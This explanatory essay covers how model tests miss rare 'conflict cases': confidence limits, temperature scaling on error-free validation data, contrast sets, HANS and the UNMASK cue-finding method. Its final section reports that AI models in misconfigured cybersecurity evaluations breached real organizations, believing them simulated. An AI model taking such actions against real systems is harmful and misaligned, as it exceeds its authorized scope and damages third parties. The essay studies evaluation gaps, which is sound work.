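If a model passes all 1,000 trials in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%. The 95% describes the method, in that if the true rate were above 0.3%, fewer than 5% of such tests would have no failures. An estimate of the failure rate would be lower than this limit. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, gives a probability of about 0.1% that the next trial will fail, a third of the limit.

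### When conflict cases become common

Suppose conflict cases make up one in 100,000 inputs, and a model always follows the regularity but makes no other mistakes. It will get a perfect score on any test that contains no conflict case. The probability that a test of 1,000 inputs contains none is (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%.

| Inputs in the test | Chance that the test contains no conflict case | Limit on the failure rate if the test is clean |
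|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 300,000 | 5% | 0.001% |

If conflict cases then make up 10% of inputs in deployment, the model fails on about 10% of all inputs. That is more than 30 times the limit from the test of 1,000, though the limit was correct for inputs like those in the test, on which the true failure rate was only 0.001%. The limit applies to deployment only if test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, and here they did not, even though the trials may have been independent in both settings.

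To see what the test left out, let *a* be the failure rate on ordinary inputs and *c* the failure rate on conflict cases. The overall failure rate is

R = (1 − q)a + qc.

A test of 1,000 ordinary inputs with no failures limits the failure rate on ordinary inputs (*a*) to about 0.3%, but the failure rate on conflict cases (*c*) can still be anything from 0% to 100%. For this model, *a* is 0% and *c* is 100%, so the overall failure rate (R) equals the share of conflict cases (*q*).

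Testing conflict cases separately solves this problem if the tester can find or make them. If a model passes 300 without a mistake, the rule of three limits *c* to about 1%. Together with the limit on *a*, this keeps R below about 1% for any mixture of ordinary inputs and conflict cases. Each limit has a 5% chance of error, so we can be at least 90% confident in the combined claim. The claim also assumes that later conflict cases resemble the 300 in the test, so testing a model on pictures of dogs with an extra leg gives little evidence about how it will treat dogs with two tails.

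A tester who knows how the mixture will change still needs conflict cases. Matching the old test to deployment means giving each conflict case a weight of 0.1/0.00001, or 10,000. But 99% of tests with 1,000 inputs contain no conflict case, so their corrected failure rate is still 0%. A test with exactly one gives a rate of 10,000/1,000, or 1,000%. The average over many tests is the correct 10%, but no single test comes near it.

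A small sample from the new setting is much more useful. If 10% of inputs there are conflict cases, a sample of 30 will contain at least one about 96% of the time. But someone has to collect the sample early enough to prevent harm and supply the correct answers. A small sample also helps less if conflict cases stay rare but each mistake does serious harm.

### Fitting confidence to a test without mistakes

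The same gap can mislead a developer who tries to correct a model's confidence. In temperature scaling, developers usually choose the constant *T* that gives the lowest log loss on held-out validation data. Suppose there are two possible answers, and let mᵢ be the logit of the right answer to example *i* minus the logit of the wrong one. The average log loss is

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ/T)).

If the model gets every validation example right, every mᵢ is positive. Lowering *T* then increases every mᵢ/T and shrinks every term of the sum. The loss keeps falling as *T* approaches zero, so no positive temperature minimizes it. The same happens with more than two possible answers, because the right answer has the highest logit in every example.

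As *T* falls, the model's confidence in all its answers approaches 100%, including its wrong answers to conflict cases. In this example, its confidence starts at 90% for right answers on ordinary inputs and 75% for the wrong answer to a conflict case.

| Temperature | Confidence on ordinary inputs (right) | Confidence in the conflict case (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 90% |
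| 0.25 | 99.98% | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | 99.998% |

In practice, the fitting program stops above zero because it reaches a limit on *T* or runs out of steps. The model's final confidence then depends on a setting unrelated to how reliable the model is.

The correction goes in the wrong direction because the model appears underconfident by 10 points on the validation data, where it is right 100% of the time with 90% confidence. Some of that lower confidence might have been appropriate for conflict cases, but the validation data cannot show this.

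A single mistake in the validation data keeps *T* above zero. Suppose the model gets 999 of 1,000 examples right and has the same confidence in every answer. If that confidence was originally 90%, minimizing the log loss raises it to 99.9%, with a temperature of about 0.32. The same temperature raises the confidence in the conflict case from 75% to about 97%. This is better than 100%, but the one mistake may have come from a blurred photograph and have no connection to the regularity. Validation data with many mistakes can have the same weakness. Su and colleagues found that in their largest benchmark, most of the error on new kinds of animal and object remained after recalibration on familiar kinds.

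Some systems send an answer to a person for review when the model's confidence is below a threshold. A developer might choose the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate among the remaining answers below 1%. If the validation data contain no mistakes, a threshold of zero meets this condition, and the system never sends an answer for review.

### Editing examples in pairs

Testers can supply the missing cases by editing existing examples. They make a small change that reverses the correct answer but leaves the cue in place, then test the model on both versions. A *contrast set* is a collection of such edits to ordinary test examples. The altered images in CounterCount follow the same idea.

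Pairs also allow a stricter score, which gives credit only when both answers in a pair are right. A model that always follows the regularity gets the original right and the edited version wrong, so it scores 50% on individual examples but 0% on pairs. Guessing between two possible answers would score 25% on pairs, so the stricter score can distinguish a model that follows the regularity from one that guesses.

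The main weakness is that the edits cover only the features editors choose to change. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) studied this problem in training data. One of its examples describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from this description. An editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, a model can get all the pairs right while ignoring the number.

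To measure the effect, Joshi and He sorted edits into types and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples, half originals and half edited versions. For comparison, they also trained the model on the same number of ordinary examples. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on several types of edit.

| Training examples in Joshi and He's experiment | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed numbers | Changed negation |
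|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

The last model would look like the best of the three in a test that used only inserted words, and the worst in one that used only changes of negation. Training on a broader, more varied category of edits helped. A model trained on pairs in which editors had replaced whole phrases scored 77.1% on replaced words and 76.4% on inserted ones.

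Joshi and He explain the losses with a simple linear model. When editors reverse the answer but leave a feature alone, that feature appears equally often with both answers, so the model learns to ignore it. The editors want this if the feature is a false cue, but the model also learns to ignore reliable evidence that nobody edited. In their setting, if the edited features account for less than about 77% of the total squared strength of the reliable features, training on the pairs gives a larger error than training without them.

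People who write edits can also introduce new patterns. A hurried editor may reverse many answers by adding "not", which makes negation a cue. Joshi and He found that one collection of edited pairs strengthened two known false cues, shared words and negation, although the edits were meant to weaken such cues.

### Diagnostic sets

A diagnostic set starts from a suspected rule and collects cases in which the rule fails. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built one called HANS for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models used three shortcuts, each of which gives the answer yes under a different condition:

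- **Lexical overlap:** the first sentence contains all the words of the second, as with the earlier sentences about the doctor and the lawyer.
- **Subsequence:** the second sentence is an unbroken run of words in the first. This gives the wrong answer for "the judge near the singer fell" and "the singer fell".
- **Constituent:** the second sentence is a complete grammatical part of the first. This gives the wrong answer for "if the pilot slept, the guard shouted" and "the pilot slept".

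Models trained on MNLI, the standard training set for the task, did very poorly on HANS. They included BERT, one of the best language models of the time. Because the designers chose cases where particular shortcuts fail, the low scores suggested that the models were relying on those shortcuts, which an ordinary test could not have shown.

More recent tests of the same kinds of model gave similar results. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI three times each. BERT averaged about 52% on HANS and RoBERTa about 74%. The shortcuts always give the answer yes, which is correct for half of the examples in HANS, so a model that relied on them completely would score 50%, close to BERT's average.

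RoBERTa's better score does not mean that it avoids false cues in general. Ravuru and Srivastava also trained both models to identify toxic online comments, a task in which a model may wrongly treat the mention of a demographic group as a sign of toxicity. They grouped the test comments by toxicity and by which of eight identities each comment mentioned, then scored each model by its lowest accuracy in any of the 16 groups. RoBERTa scored 55.7%, slightly below BERT's 59.0%. BERT's average accuracy on the task was 92.6%, so the problem was again not visible in the overall score.

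Diagnostic sets can also become less informative with age. HANS has been public since 2019, and current language models may have learned from its examples. A model with a high score might then have learned to handle only the three shortcuts HANS tests, or only the kinds of sentence it contains, and still rely on other shortcuts.

### Searching for cues automatically

HANS depends on researchers guessing which shortcuts a model uses. In Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, a language model does most of the guessing. It receives batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains *never*". It writes each pattern as a short function that returns true or false, so a program can check every example for it.

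The next step is to keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. In MNLI, for instance, the odds that two sentences contradict each other are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. This pattern in the data doesn't show that a trained model uses the word.

UNMASK therefore looks for examples in which the cue is present but its usual label is wrong, and measures

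P(model gives the usual label | cue present, usual label wrong).

If a classifier gives a label significantly more often when a cue is present than when it is absent, it may be relying on the cue. Researchers can check this by having a language model remove the cue from examples without changing the correct answer. A program confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model confirms that the correct answer is the same. If the edit lowers the classifier's probability for that label, the classifier probably depended on the cue.

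The method selected ten patterns from MNLI, including three forms of word overlap. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on one of the strongest, in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", although this pattern raised the odds of a contradiction about tenfold. The strength of a pattern in the data is therefore not enough to show that a model has adopted it.

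Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to reduce the models' reliance on false cues. Their most effective method raised BERT's score on HANS by 12.6 points, to 65.0%. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples changed by no more than 1.2 points, so the ordinary test alone would have shown almost no difference between the two versions.

UNMASK works best on regularities that have a few counterexamples. It searches the training data for examples where the cue is present but its usual label is wrong. An unbroken regularity has no such examples, so there is no rate to measure. An optional filter also discards any cue that appears in nearly all examples with a given label, because such a cue is probably part of what the label means. The filter would also discard a false cue that appeared in every example with that label, because it could not tell the two apart. The editing step does not need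 existing counterexamples, so a tester could still use it alone on a cue they already suspected.

The patterns and the edits have limits too. A short piece of code can't capture every cue, and Ravuru and Srivastava list topic and writing style among those that UNMASK misses. Among the toxic comments, it found patterns containing words for six of the eight identities but missed "male" and "female". An edit can also change more than the intended cue, and when it removes several cues together, the measured effect is an upper limit for each. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 left the correct answer unchanged.

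### Conditions that nobody thought to test

All these tests require a person or program to propose the regularity to break. An unbroken regularity is especially easy to overlook because the data contain no exceptions to draw attention to it. Few people examining a set of handwritten digits would think to ask what happens when a corner pixel is white.

A model's environment can also contain regularities that never had counterexamples in training. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three models breached real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, having treated real systems as part of a simulated exercise. The prompt had told them that the environment was a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later revised this account. It found that two of the models had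 interpreted evidence with a bias towards a simulation, while the third had recognized its target as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. Anthropic suggests that training in many simulated environments may have biased its models towards assuming a simulation when they are uncertain, but it found no definitive root cause. Before release, Anthropic had never tested the models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope.
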